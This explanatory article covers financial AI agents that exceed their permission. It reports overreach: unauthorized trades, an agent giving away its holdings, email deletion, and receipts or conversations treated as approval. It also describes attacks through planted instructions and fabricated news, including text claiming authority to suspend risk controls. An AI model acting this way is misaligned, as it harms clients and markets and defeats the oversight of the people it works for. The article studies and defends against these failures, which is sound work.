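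HodlFM also reports a different explanation from an X user, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point. Pash's account is more convincing because the transfer emptied the agent's holding, which was close to the 5% of supply it had received. A misplaced decimal point would have matched that amount only by coincidence. In either case, the agent made a factual error, about what it owned or about the units.

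In Pash's account, the agent understood that it was free to make small gifts but was wrong about how many tokens it had just bought. This does not match Finder's use of the incident as an example of a system misreading a plain-language instruction.

Whether Pash had permitted the transfer is less clear. Taken literally, "whatever he wanted" covers a gift of any size. But Pash had also told the agent to "make no mistakes", and HodlFM describes the project's goal as turning $50,000 into $1 million. Given that context, a reasonable reader would not think the agent had permission to give away its largest asset by accident. The transfer resulted from a factual error on either reading, but on the second it was also overreach.

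The agent had permission for the gift it meant to make, so this was not a context-to-authority failure on either reading. If it had known its balance, it would have sent about $300. A limit of $500 per gift would also have prevented the loss, even if the agent had still made its mistake.

The agent that deleted email also ran on OpenClaw and lost part of its memory, in this case an instruction that limited what it could do. Checking the inbox more carefully would not have restored that instruction.

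### How to classify a loss

The following steps work for a single trade, transfer or piece of advice.

1. Choose one effect and note when it happened. Treat anything the agent later said about it as a separate effect.
2. Find the grant in force at that moment and read it as a reasonable person would, including any amounts and conditions. If it did not cover the effect, the agent overreached, even if the client made money.
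3. If the agent overreached, look for the reason. It may have taken something in its context for permission, been wrong about an amount or a condition, or known the limit and ignored it.
4. Check the claims the agent relied on against the sources it had and against what was true.
5. Judge its forecast by what it could have known at the time, and ignore how the trade turned out.
6. If there is more than one fault, imagine correcting each of them alone and ask whether the loss would still have happened.

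If none of the steps reveals a fault, the loss was bad luck or somebody else's mistake, such as a broker's.

A client tells an agent to buy 50 shares if earnings, excluding one-off gains, beat the forecast by at least 10 cents. The agent overlooks a one-off gain on an office building, gives the shares a 90% chance of rising, and buys. The price then falls, and the client loses money. The agent misread the earnings report, forecast badly, and bought outside its mandate, because earnings without the gain did not meet the client's condition.

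The agent would still have bought with a more modest forecast, because its mandate depended only on earnings. It would not have bought if it had read the report correctly. The misreading, not the poor forecast, therefore caused both the overreach and the loss.

The result is different if the client asked only for suggestions. Suppose the agent misread the report in the same way and bought because the shares looked cheap. Either reading the report correctly or keeping to the client's request would have prevented the purchase, so both faults caused the loss. If the developer fixed only the misreading, the agent could still buy without permission the next time a company reported a real surprise.

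## Six ways in which information is taken for permission

A developer repairing an agent that buys shares when asked for suggestions needs to know what the agent mistook for permission. Tang and colleagues, who named the context-to-authority failure, describe six patterns of it in financial agents. In each pattern, the text the agent relies on can be accurate, well sourced and useful but does not authorize the agent's next action. They sort the patterns into four classes of threat, lettered A to D.

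| What the agent does | Name in the paper | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Restates a soft signal as a firm claim or an order | Signal hardening | A |
| Uses evidence after it has expired | Evidence staleness | B |
| Covers missing evidence with confident prose | Coverage debt hiding | A |
| Treats a record of one step as approval of another | Receipt misuse | C |
| Turns a conversation directly into a risk rule | Dialogue-to-policy deployment | D |
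| Repeats an earlier answer after the dialogue has changed what it commits to | Authority drift across turns | B |

In class A, a fluently worded statement is stronger than the evidence supports. In class B, something has changed since the agent obtained its evidence or permission. Class C covers records used for the wrong purpose, and class D covers loose talk that gets enforced as a rule. The paper calls the classes "adversaries", but none requires an attacker. Planted text can cause all six failures, but so can honest text.

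### A soft signal becomes an order

Momentum is the tendency of a price that has been rising to keep rising. In a trading system with several models, "momentum is strong" can become "buy now" as one model summarizes another's output, and the last model then places an order that no person requested.

An advisory agent can do the same with an analyst's comment that a stock looks attractive. If the agent tells a customer "you should buy this", it turns a remark addressed to everyone into a personal recommendation without checking whether the stock suits that customer. The SEC's best-interest rule requires brokers to make that check.

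Language models tend to strengthen claims when they restate them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

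Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical text. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific text, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. These rates are approximate because human readers often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain. None of the text was financial, but trading systems with several roles also restate one view several times, so its stated certainty could plausibly rise in the same way.

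*Fin-Bias* (2026) provides some evidence from finance too. It asked models to rate stocks from analysts' reports, with the analyst's own rating either left in or removed. For nearly every model and sector, the models' ratings followed the analyst's much more closely when it was left in. The models were therefore responding to the analyst's rating as well as to the reasons for it, though agreeing with an analyst is not in itself a mistake.

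The trading system could have reported strong momentum without further permission, but it needed the client's approval or a mandate such as "buy 50 shares when momentum is strong" to place the order.

### Evidence used after it has expired

A client with $5,000 in cash tells an agent to buy 50 shares without borrowing. The agent reads the balance at 9:35. At 10:00 the client's regular investment in a fund takes $3,000. At 10:05 the agent, still relying on the earlier balance, buys the shares for $4,205. The account allows borrowing, so the order goes through, and the client now owes the broker $2,205.

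Tang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent calculates the available margin from a snapshot taken before the portfolio was rebalanced. (Margin is the collateral a broker requires for borrowing or for risky positions.) Their customer-service cases include an agent quoting a promotional fee after the promotion has ended and an agent promising a withdrawal time based on a blockchain reading taken before the network became congested. In each case, the information was correct when the agent retrieved it but out of date by the time the agent used it.

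Different kinds of evidence expire at different speeds. Tang and colleagues propose a scheme in which a blockchain reading is valid for seconds, a fee schedule for minutes, and a portfolio snapshot for only one action. These limits are design choices, and a firm trading in fast markets might want shorter ones.

Giving the agent the current date does not solve the problem. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses service conversations in Chinese in which a user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up, then returns 30 or 120 days after it and asks how to plan the evening. In 346 responses, the model had the current date and its reasoning was visible. It noted in its reasoning that the appointment had passed in 342 of these responses, but in 116 of those 342 it still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

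Two of the four models made 111 of the 116 errors, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none, so a model can avoid them. No model made these errors when the software explicitly identified the appointment date as past. A trading agent may likewise do better with a balance marked "expired" than with one marked "9:35".

With this fix, the models used words associated with a completed appointment in 54% of the answers, although nobody had recorded whether the user went. That count includes hedged mentions, so the share that wrongly assumed attendance is probably lower. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) also found that agents sometimes relied too much on earlier parts of a conversation and sometimes too little.

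Some information stops working when it expires. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with items such as login tokens and signed web links, which the issuing system rejects if they are out of date or altered. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of its runs. An agent that uses an expired token gets an error message, but an agent that uses an old account balance gets no warning, because the balance is still a valid number.

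In the example, the agent should have read the balance again just before ordering. It would have found $2,000, which was not enough to buy the shares without borrowing, and could have asked the client what to do.

### Missing evidence behind confident prose

Coverage debt is the list of required evidence and checks that are missing, out of date or invalid for a proposed action. An agent hides this debt when it writes as if the list were empty.

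Suppose a firm lets an agent trade a strategy only after a backtest that includes slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. The agent runs a backtest without slippage, finds an average gain of 0.10% per trade, writes that "backtest results suggest the strategy is profitable", and starts trading. That sentence accurately describes the backtest, but if slippage costs 0.15% per trade, the strategy loses an average of 0.05% per trade.

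A customer asks an advisory agent how to withdraw money, and the agent replies with the standard procedure. The procedure applies only in certain countries, and the agent has not checked where the customer lives. If the answer sounds confident, the customer has no reason to suspect that the agent skipped this check.

*Recall Isn't Enough* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tried to measure how often this happens. The team wrote 360 cases about people making decisions about matters such as investments, careers and moving house. In one setup, they put a person's whole history into the prompt of the model MiniMax-M2.7, which committed to an option in 282 cases. Of those commitments, 41% lacked evidence that the case required, and 13% broke a hard constraint. One illustration is a plan to relocate that assumes the person's partner has agreed,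 though nothing in the record shows it.

The researchers designed the cases to provoke such failures and decided themselves what evidence each one required, so the rates don't measure how often agents fail this way in ordinary use. The rates suggest that giving a model more of the record is not enough for it to detect what is missing.

The agent with the incomplete backtest was allowed either to add slippage and rerun the test or to trade with simulated money until somebody did. Its permission depended on slippage only because the firm had made that a condition. Without that condition, the agent would still have done poor research, but it would have stayed within its mandate.

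### A record of one step used as approval of another

A receipt is a record that a step was completed or approved, and it permits only the action it was issued for. Before sending a large order, a trading desk's software may reserve margin for it. The reservation shows only that the collateral is available. A person or program still has to check that the price is still acceptable and that the order fits within the desk's risk limits before the order goes out.

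An agent may later find the reservation in its context, mistake it for an approval and send the order. The two are easy to confuse because a reservation can also list the stock and quantity and include the word "confirmed". A retail agent could make the same mistake if Robinhood's order simulator returns no warnings and the agent treats that as clearance to place the order, although the client asked only for suggestions.

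In customer service, an agent might ask which account a customer means, get an answer, and mark the question as resolved. It might later use that completed step to justify recommending a way to withdraw money, without checking whether the customer is eligible to use it.

Software developers face the same problem, which *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls "authority laundering". It happens when something that should only inform an action is used to choose, approve or trigger it. For example, a test log can show which file failed. But if an agent copies the word "approved" from that log into the approval field of a request, software that checks only the format would accept the request even though nobody has approved it.

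Before sending the desk's order, the agent needed an approval for that specific order. The approval had to cover the stock, quantity, account and acceptable price, and still be in force when the order went out. Tang and colleagues built a control that requires this. In one demonstration, all five proposals had a budget reserved, but only two received full approval.

### A conversation becomes a risk rule

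Suppose a risk manager tells an agent, "Block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent." The instruction, an example from Tang and colleagues, sounds exact. But a drawdown is a fall from some earlier value, and the manager has not specified which one. If $R$ is the reference value and $V$ the current value, the drawdown is

$$D = \frac{R - V}{R}$$

A portfolio now stands at 98.5, in millions of dollars. It began the month at 100, peaked at 104 and opened today at 100.5.

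| Measured from | Reference value | Drawdown at 98.5 | Does the rule fire? | It fires below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The peak | 104 | 5.3% | Yes | 98.8 |
| The day's opening value | 100.5 | 2.0% | No | 95.5 |
| The start of the month | 100 | 1.5% | No | 95.0 |

The manager's words allow an agent to measure losses from either the peak or the start of the month. An agent that uses the peak stops trading now, while one that uses the start of the month stops only after the portfolio loses another $3.5 million.

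The gap can grow over time, because a rule based on the opening value resets every morning. A portfolio that falls 3% a day for four days loses 11.5% in total without triggering it. If the rule measured losses from the peak, it would trigger by the second day.

If the agent measures the drawdown from the peak and "block" means selling everything, the portfolio will sit in cash at 98.5. It cannot climb back above 98.8, so the block will last until somebody lifts it. The manager may have meant only that the strategies should not open new positions. The instruction also doesn't specify which strategies it covers, who can end the block, or how recent the portfolio's value must be. If the agent uses a value of 99 from before the latest fall, it will calculate a drawdown from the peak of 4.8%, which will not trigger the block.

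The manager clearly wanted a limit and may well have had the right to set one. But an agent that fills these gaps itself and activates the rule has made several decisions that belonged to the manager.

An advisory agent can mistake a client's expression of distress for a standing instruction. After a bad week in the market, a client writes, "I never want to go through that again," and the agent saves a rule that excludes shares from all future recommendations. Two years later, it still offers the client only bonds.

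More detailed instructions would help, but models also make mistakes in turning them into code. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) generated trading programs, had a model describe each one in a trader's everyday language, and asked other models to write the program from the description. They ran both versions on the same Bitcoin prices and compared their positions every 15 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 exactly reproduced the original's behaviour on 57.5% of 200 tasks. Another 27.5% of its programs ran without errors but matched the original in less than 90% of the periods when either program held a position or called for one.

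One fault in these tests was in the stop-loss rules, which sell a holding when its price falls by a set percentage. The code measured the fall from the latest price instead of the purchase price. With a 5% stop, shares bought at $84.10 should be sold at about $79.90. If the code resets the stop every 15 minutes, the price can fall by 1% in each interval without ever triggering a sale.

A model that judged the programs by reading their code approved all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures, although it rejected all seven programs that implemented an entirely different strategy. Wang and colleagues note that some mismatches may come from ambiguous descriptions, which would make those cases more like the drawdown rule. The test also used only one asset, and models wrote the descriptions.

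The agent would have had permission for the drawdown rule if it had written out every choice, shown the manager what the finished rule would have done on past data, and received approval for that version from someone entitled to set the firm's limits. Tang and colleagues also want a trial period in which the rule runs without blocking anything. Approval of the original sentence is not enough because it fits at least three different rules.

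### An earlier answer repeated in a changed conversation

An agent that is allowed to give advice recommends a stock in the morning. At noon the company warns that its profits will fall. When the client asks again in the afternoon, the agent repeats its recommendation without reassessing the stock. The recommendation still relies on the morning's analysis, which didn't account for the profit warning.

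The same words can have a different effect later in a conversation, even when there has been no news. Suppose the agent tells a client that a stock is "a reasonable purchase for a long-term investor". The client mentions needing the money for a house deposit next month, then asks, "So should I go ahead?" If the agent repeats the sentence, it is as true as before, but the client will probably hear it as a yes.

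A model's earlier answers are part of its context, and it can easily copy them. Su and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned that the appointment had passed, then repeated an old note almost word for word, telling users to rest that night and try again the next day.

The agent should have treated the client's second question as a new one and worked out what answering it would now commit the agent to. It was free to tell the client that shares are a poor investment for money needed within a month.

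### Three failures at a digital-asset platform

Tang and colleagues report three real failures by a customer-service agent at the digital-asset platform that later adopted their control.

In one case, a user asked how to reset their identity verification. The agent retrieved a procedure that didn't allow resets in restricted jurisdictions and based its answer on it. The user then discussed a separate account-recovery problem and asked about the reset again. The agent retrieved the same procedure and gave essentially the same answer.

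In another, a customer's fee depended on their account tier, which was not the default. The agent's record of the tier was missing or out of date, but the agent used the general fee schedule and presented the result as the fee for that account.

In the last case, someone in a restricted jurisdiction repeated a question. The system correctly recognized that the standard procedure had ended, but it moved to the next step without the information needed to determine where to send the case.

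These incidents show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but little more. They are the only three that the platform approved for publication, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. The paper paraphrases the conversations and omits times, customer details and the platform's internal rules, so outsiders cannot check the classification. A second analyst confirmed that the old system had stopped none of the three, but the paper includes them because they were failures, so that result doesn't measure how well the old system worked.

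The people who built the new control also reconstructed, after the fact, what it would have done. None of the incidents involved a trade or a risk rule, and the paper has no real case of a signal becoming an order, a reservation being taken for an approval, or a conversation becoming an enforced limit.

### Which patterns are really about permission

A failure is about permission if it would still have happened had the agent's information been correct. This is the same test used in the last step for classifying a loss.

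The stale balance largely fails this test. "The account holds $5,000" was false at 10:05, so it was a factual error, and it led to overreach only because the client had forbidden borrowing. The fee quote at the digital-asset platform is similar, because it was an unsupported claim about the customer's account that a correct record of the tier would probably have prevented.

Missing evidence is also a factual problem when the agent claims more than it has found out. Signal hardening has two parts. If the agent turns "momentum is strong" into "this will be profitable", it has made an overconfident forecast, and restoring the original wording would fix it. If the agent also places an order, restoring the wording would not make the order permitted. Belem and colleagues treat a sentence's certainty as separate from its truth, but a sentence more certain than its source is still an unsupported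 claim in the sense used here.

The other three patterns pass the test more clearly. A margin reservation can be genuine, with every figure correct. The risk manager did say "five percent". The agent's remark about long-term investors was true both times. Checking these facts again would not have given the agent permission to act.

The six patterns also overlap. Tang and colleagues use an outdated fee quote as an example of expired evidence and elsewhere compare it to the repeated answer. An agent that relies on a morning margin reservation to send an afternoon order has misused a receipt, which may also have expired. The drawdown rule that uses an old portfolio value combines a vague conversation with expired evidence. The four broader classes remove some of this overlap, since expired evidence and repeated answers both belong to class B, but the margin and drawdown cases still fall into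 two classes each. A researcher counting failures would therefore need a rule for assigning mixed cases, and the paper does not provide one.

The six patterns also don't quite cover an agent that takes technical access for permission. In the running example, the agent could buy the 50 shares because the client had connected it to the account and switched off confirmation. An agent may take that access for permission, as OpenAI's research model may have done when it spent from a wallet whose seed phrase was public. Receipt misuse is the closest pattern, but it involves a record of a completed step rather than a working connection.

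*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies overreach by which of four kinds of limit the agent crosses: which data it may read, which tools it may use, how far the task extends, and how long it may continue. Under that scheme, the purchase of 50 shares went beyond the task, whatever led the agent to make it. Software can detect such a breach by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of forbidden ones, without working out why the agent made them. That makes the scheme better suited to measuring how often agents overreach. A developer who wants to prevent the next breach still needs to know the cause, because asking for a fresh price won't help an agent that mistakes a reservation for an approval.

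### What the repeated answer shows about permission

Tang and colleagues introduce their whole account with the repeated identity-reset answer because the text, source and facts stayed the same while, in their view, the permission changed. The example is weaker than it looks, since the user asked the same question twice and got the same correct answer, which many people would call unhelpful but few would call unauthorized.

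The second answer was unauthorized if the platform had a rule that its agent could give a standard answer only once and must then pass the customer to a person. The platform's rules from the time are confidential, and the paper derives this limit from the policy of the control that came later. If no such limit existed at the time, the agent gave poor service without exceeding its permission.

The general point still holds, because permission covers an act in particular circumstances, so the same words may be permitted in one situation and not in another. The client with the house deposit is a clearer example. An agent allowed to give only general information was not permitted to repeat its sentence after the client asked for personal advice.

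## Fabricated news and instructions planted in documents

Someone who wants an agent to buy a stock can lie to it about the company or tell it to buy. Both attacks need only text that the agent will read, such as a social media post or a page in its search results, but they exploit different weaknesses.

Suppose a client lets an agent trade one stock on news as it sees fit, up to 50 shares. A stranger posts a false report that a larger rival has agreed to buy the company, and the agent believes it and buys 50 shares. The agent has made a factual error, but the client permitted trades of this kind, so it has not overreached. (If the client had permitted a purchase only after a genuine offer, the false report would also have taken the agent outside its mandate.)

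Now suppose the client asked only for suggestions. The agent retrieves an accurate article about the company, but somebody has hidden an instruction in it for AI agents to buy 50 shares. This is prompt injection. An agent that obeys commits a context-to-authority failure, even if it gets every fact about the company right.

A document can also falsely state that the client has approved the purchase. An agent that acts on this makes both mistakes, because it is wrong about what the client did and accepts permission from a source that could not give it. Tang and colleagues' control may require evidence before a live trade, including the user's authorization. It accepts such evidence only from registered sources, so a sentence in a retrieved document cannot supply it.

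### The Associated Press hoax

The best-known attack through false news predates language-model agents. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured the president. Gambini (2015) reports in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143.5 points. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value.

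The news agency disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and prices recovered (ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013). American prosecutors later charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's government, with a conspiracy that included a terrorism hoax (U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*).

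The traders and programs that sold were reacting to a post that looked like terrible news, not following an instruction, and many of them were presumably authorized to sell. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the account was genuine.

### Which attack works more often?

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena compared the two attacks over about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. They recorded their agent's decision on each stock after it read ordinary news, then added a short planted text and ran the agent again, ten times per text in the main test. An attack succeeded if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. In 150 repeat runs without planted text, the decision never changed.

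False information changed the decision in 62% of runs, and planted instructions did so in 14%.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Invented hard news | 79% |
| Fake technical indicators | 65% |
| Apparent agreement among several sources | 62% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claims about market sentiment | 51% |
| Instructions claiming a role with authority | 23% |
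| Attempts to override the agent's instructions | 17% |
| Attempts to bypass its trading policy | 9% |
| Attempts to misuse tools | 7% |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. Its developer told it to trade on news, so false news gives it a reason to do its job, while following a planted instruction would mean abandoning that job. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions will miss false news, which contains none.

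The size of the gap is much less certain. The main test agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and had no tools, so attempts to make it misuse tools could not work as intended. Excluding those attempts raises the success rate for planted instructions to 16%. Agents connected to brokers do have tools, which planted instructions could cause them to misuse.

Most of the planted texts were also labelled as adversarial. Removing the label and placing the text among ordinary headlines made some false reports more effective. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the labelled reports but changed its decision in 46% of runs when the reports looked like normal news. Wang and Saxena did not report the same comparison for planted instructions.

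Another experiment found no such gap. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents, built on GPT-4.1 models, that read news articles and social media posts and made daily decisions on Bitcoin and four American stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. The attacker controlled a tenth of the material in one channel. Instructions hidden in social media posts produced the attacker's chosen decision on 24% to 30% of the days when the team would have decided otherwise. Fabricated news articles did so on 19% to 22% of such days, a difference that could be due to chance.

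An attacker with more access did far better. Na and colleagues inserted text directly into the input of the risk manager, the agent with the final say. The text claimed authority to suspend risk controls, and the attack succeeded on more than 95% of such days. An outsider could not normally insert text there, but the result shows that a false claim of authority can be very effective if it reaches the right agent.

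Success rates also depend on whether the planted text reaches the agent. Wang and Saxena put it directly into the agent's input. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) generated subtle financial misinformation and refined it using the agent's responses. Its exposure rate was 69% and its success rate was 27%. The evidence supports treating false news as at least as serious a threat as planted instructions, but it doesn't support a general ratio of four to one.

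### Credibility cues and the agent's position

Wang and Saxena also varied the wording of some false reports. One report, about the arrest of a chief executive, had originally changed every decision. It changed none when they removed either its reference to an official source or its urgent wording, although the central claim stayed the same. Presenting claims as unconfirmed cut their success by 60% to 80%.

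The fall from 100% to zero comes from only one story about one stock, with five runs per version. In Wang and Saxena's market study, described below, two of the three newer models sold every time they were given a headline with no stated source.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added fabricated articles to a news archive that small open models searched before forecasting events. Five articles supporting "yes" raised the average forecast by about 21 percentage points, whether they carried the name of a major news agency, an obscure site or a common outlet. This does not necessarily conflict with Wang and Saxena's result, because a model could ignore the publisher's name and still react to a mention of investigators within the story.

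Lu and Zhang's experiment also shows how a factual error becomes a forecasting error. One model gave a 15% chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would be insolvent in 2025. After the model read five false articles about the company's finances, it raised the estimate to 95%. A prediction market put the chance at 9% at the time, and Tether did not become insolvent.

What Wang and Saxena's agent already planned to do affected which fabrications changed its decisions. Fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the genuine indicators already supported the purchase. Invented hard news changed 69% of decisions in the first case and 100% in the second. The two cases involved different stocks, so the agent's plans may not explain the whole difference.

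When the agent already owned shares, none of the attacks changed its decision, but Wang and Saxena do not count this as resistance because the agent was already planning to sell. A more cautious trading policy cut the attacks' success rate to zero on three stocks the agent had no plan to buy, but left it at 70% on two it did plan to buy.

### Which teams of agents resisted

Adding agents helped in some arrangements but not in others. Wang and Saxena tested three teams on eight stocks, using one text from each of the five kinds of false information.

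| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. The aggregator instead compared the story with separate assessments of the company and its share price, and gave the trader a more cautious summary. These teams had not filtered out the false story, which still appeared in some agent's output in every run, but their traders did not act on it.

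A team that rarely reacts to anything would also score well on this test, so Wang and Saxena compared how often the teams traded on ordinary news. The team with an aggregator traded as often as the single agent, but both traded only one stock in eight. The comparison does not show whether the team would have acted on a true report of an arrest.

Na and colleagues concluded that no arrangement was inherently robust. In their tests, majority voting protected a team only when the compromised agents were too few to decide the vote.

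### One headline and 400 agents

A false report can do more damage when many agents read it at once. Wang and Saxena studied this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026) with three models from that year: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and made 324 decisions, half of them after reading a false headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

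The models also read versions of four hoaxes that moved real markets. All three sold every time in response to the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. After the Associated Press hoax, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%, but Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation.

Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the report did not name the president. With Barack Obama's name restored, it sold in only 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It seems to have recalled the event from its training data, which would not help it detect a new false report.

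Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had. The false headline reached about 93% of the agents. With 400 agents, the price fell at least 5% in every run, whichever model they followed, and the average low point was nearly 10% below the stock's true value. The price recovered within minutes as other traders bought the cheap shares, but the agents' clients had already sold.

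The speed of the selling matters as much as its size. The simulated market includes traders who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below $100. If sales arrive steadily, the price settles where these purchases balance them:

$$\text{price fall in dollars} \approx \frac{\text{shares sold per second}}{80}$$

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which lowers the price by about $2.50. The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares, but those that see the headline sell within about four minutes, at roughly 470 shares a second, which lowers the price by nearly $6. The price falls even further because the orders arrive in bunches and trading becomes thinner as the price moves.

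The scenario involves only 400 agents, but each holds $30,000 of the same thinly traded stock. The average Robinhood agent account held about $1,700 in autumn 2026, so it would take about 7,000 such accounts, all invested entirely in this stock, to hold as many shares. Agents may also act at different times. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own schedule, with decisions every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents did so in 97%.

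### What halts and loss limits changed

Wang and Saxena tested controls that work outside the language model, none of which they had found in the trading code they audited. A halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They also tested corroboration, which lets an agent act on a headline only after a second source confirms it.

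| Control, with 400 agents | Average deepest fall after the false headline |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5–9.6% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% |
| Halt | 1.1% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% |

The hard limits were less effective because many agents sold before losing anything, and 6% of runs still crashed. Corroboration worked almost perfectly in a simulation where no second source repeated the lie. When corroboration failed for a random half of the agents, 88% of runs crashed, but adding the halt and the hard limits prevented every crash.

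The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what it does when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena's limits stopped the agent without selling its shares. A conventional stop-loss, which sells the shares, led to a fall of more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in the headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares a stock's price with the average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough for that average to fall too. Wang and Saxena's halt reacts faster, but it also stops trading when nothing is wrong, on average 0.6 times in a calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

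The halt and the hard limits do not depend on whether a headline is true or what a client permitted, so they would not stop an agent from obeying a planted instruction to buy 50 shares on a quiet day.

### Can the text alone expose a false report?

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably separate false reports from true ones by reading each item alone. If a true and a false report have the same wording, the filter must either block both or let both through. The named sources and urgent tone that make a lie convincing are also common in genuine breaking news.

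*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* tested 14 models on altered financial news. When they judged single paragraphs, the best model was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and examples raised the best result to only 56.7%. Models were right 85% to 97% of the time when they could see both versions and had to say how one had been altered.

Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, trained models on the same kind of altered news and reached 95% to 96% accuracy without giving them the originals, which appears to contradict the argument. But one of their examples differs from the original only in saying that Hilton's shares rose 0.6% instead of 11.2%, and nothing in the wording shows which figure is right.

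The trained models' errors were concentrated in stories for which neither version had appeared in the training data. This suggests that the models had memorized many of the original stories and were in effect comparing the two versions, though Hoang and Nguyen do not give this explanation. The models may also have learned to recognize the style of GPT-4.1, which wrote the false versions. Neither ability would help them detect new fabricated stories written in a different style.

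Filters based on style are also fragile. One filter that Lu and Zhang tested caught all of their machine-written articles while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine news. After they made a small change to how they generated the articles, it caught only 31%. Even a perfect filter of this kind would flag true articles if a machine wrote them.

An agent can still detect some fabricated news from its content, because a report may contradict itself or prices the agent can already see. GPT-4o, a larger model than the main test agent, rejected all the fake indicators in one small test, though the later GPT-5 accepted 60% of them. An agent can also recognize that a claim needs confirmation without knowing whether it is false, as Luna did with the Associated Press hoax. However, waiting for confirmation also makes the agent react late to true news.

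Checking the publisher helps but is not enough either. Lu and Zhang's list of approved publishers removed the effect of false articles from unknown sites, but the full effect returned when the same articles falsely carried an approved publisher's name. More sources help only if they are independent. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median protected against one false article, but five false articles dominated the result.

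Planted instructions are easier to deal with in principle than fabricated news, because nobody has to work out whether they are true. Software can ignore a news article's claim that the client approved a purchase and look for the approval in the client's own instructions.

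## How often agents go beyond their permission

An agent can exceed its permission even when nobody has planted text for it to read. In 2026, several research groups measured how often this happens, mostly with general-purpose agents that handle email, files, purchases and bookings.

### Counting overreach apart from harm and success

The usual scores for agents do not show when an agent has exceeded its permission. An agent that suggests a sensible trade and then makes it without permission gets full marks on a test of task success, and it also passes a test of harm if the trade does no damage.

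Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, score permission separately. Each task in their test, AuthorizationBench, has an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the instruction does not permit. In the running example, the client's instruction would be to watch the stock and suggest trades. A useful suggestion would complete the task, and placing an order would be listed as unpermitted. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any listed action, whether or not it finishes the task or harms anyone.

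The test environment does not block the unpermitted actions, because being able to do something doesn't give an agent permission to do it. The agent can always complete the task without them. It can also ask questions of a simulated user, played by another model. This user refuses any unpermitted action the agent proposes but never warns the agent unprompted.

An agent that does nothing never exceeds its permission, so a low rate of violations means little unless the agent also did its work. *ReguSim* (2026), which checks simulated trades against market rules, found that agents with few rejected orders may have traded little.

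### AuthorizationBench: one run in five

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. They turned these into 44 tasks and used language models to write 242 variations. Four models attempted all 286 tasks at low and high reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

| | Stayed within permission | Overreached |
|---|---|---|
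| Completed the task | 5,118 (74.6%) | 1,209 (17.6%) |
| Did not complete it | 431 (6.3%) | 106 (1.5%) |

Agents exceeded their permission in 19.2% of all runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Both models completed about 95% of their tasks, and task completion did not correlate with staying within permission across the 24 configurations.

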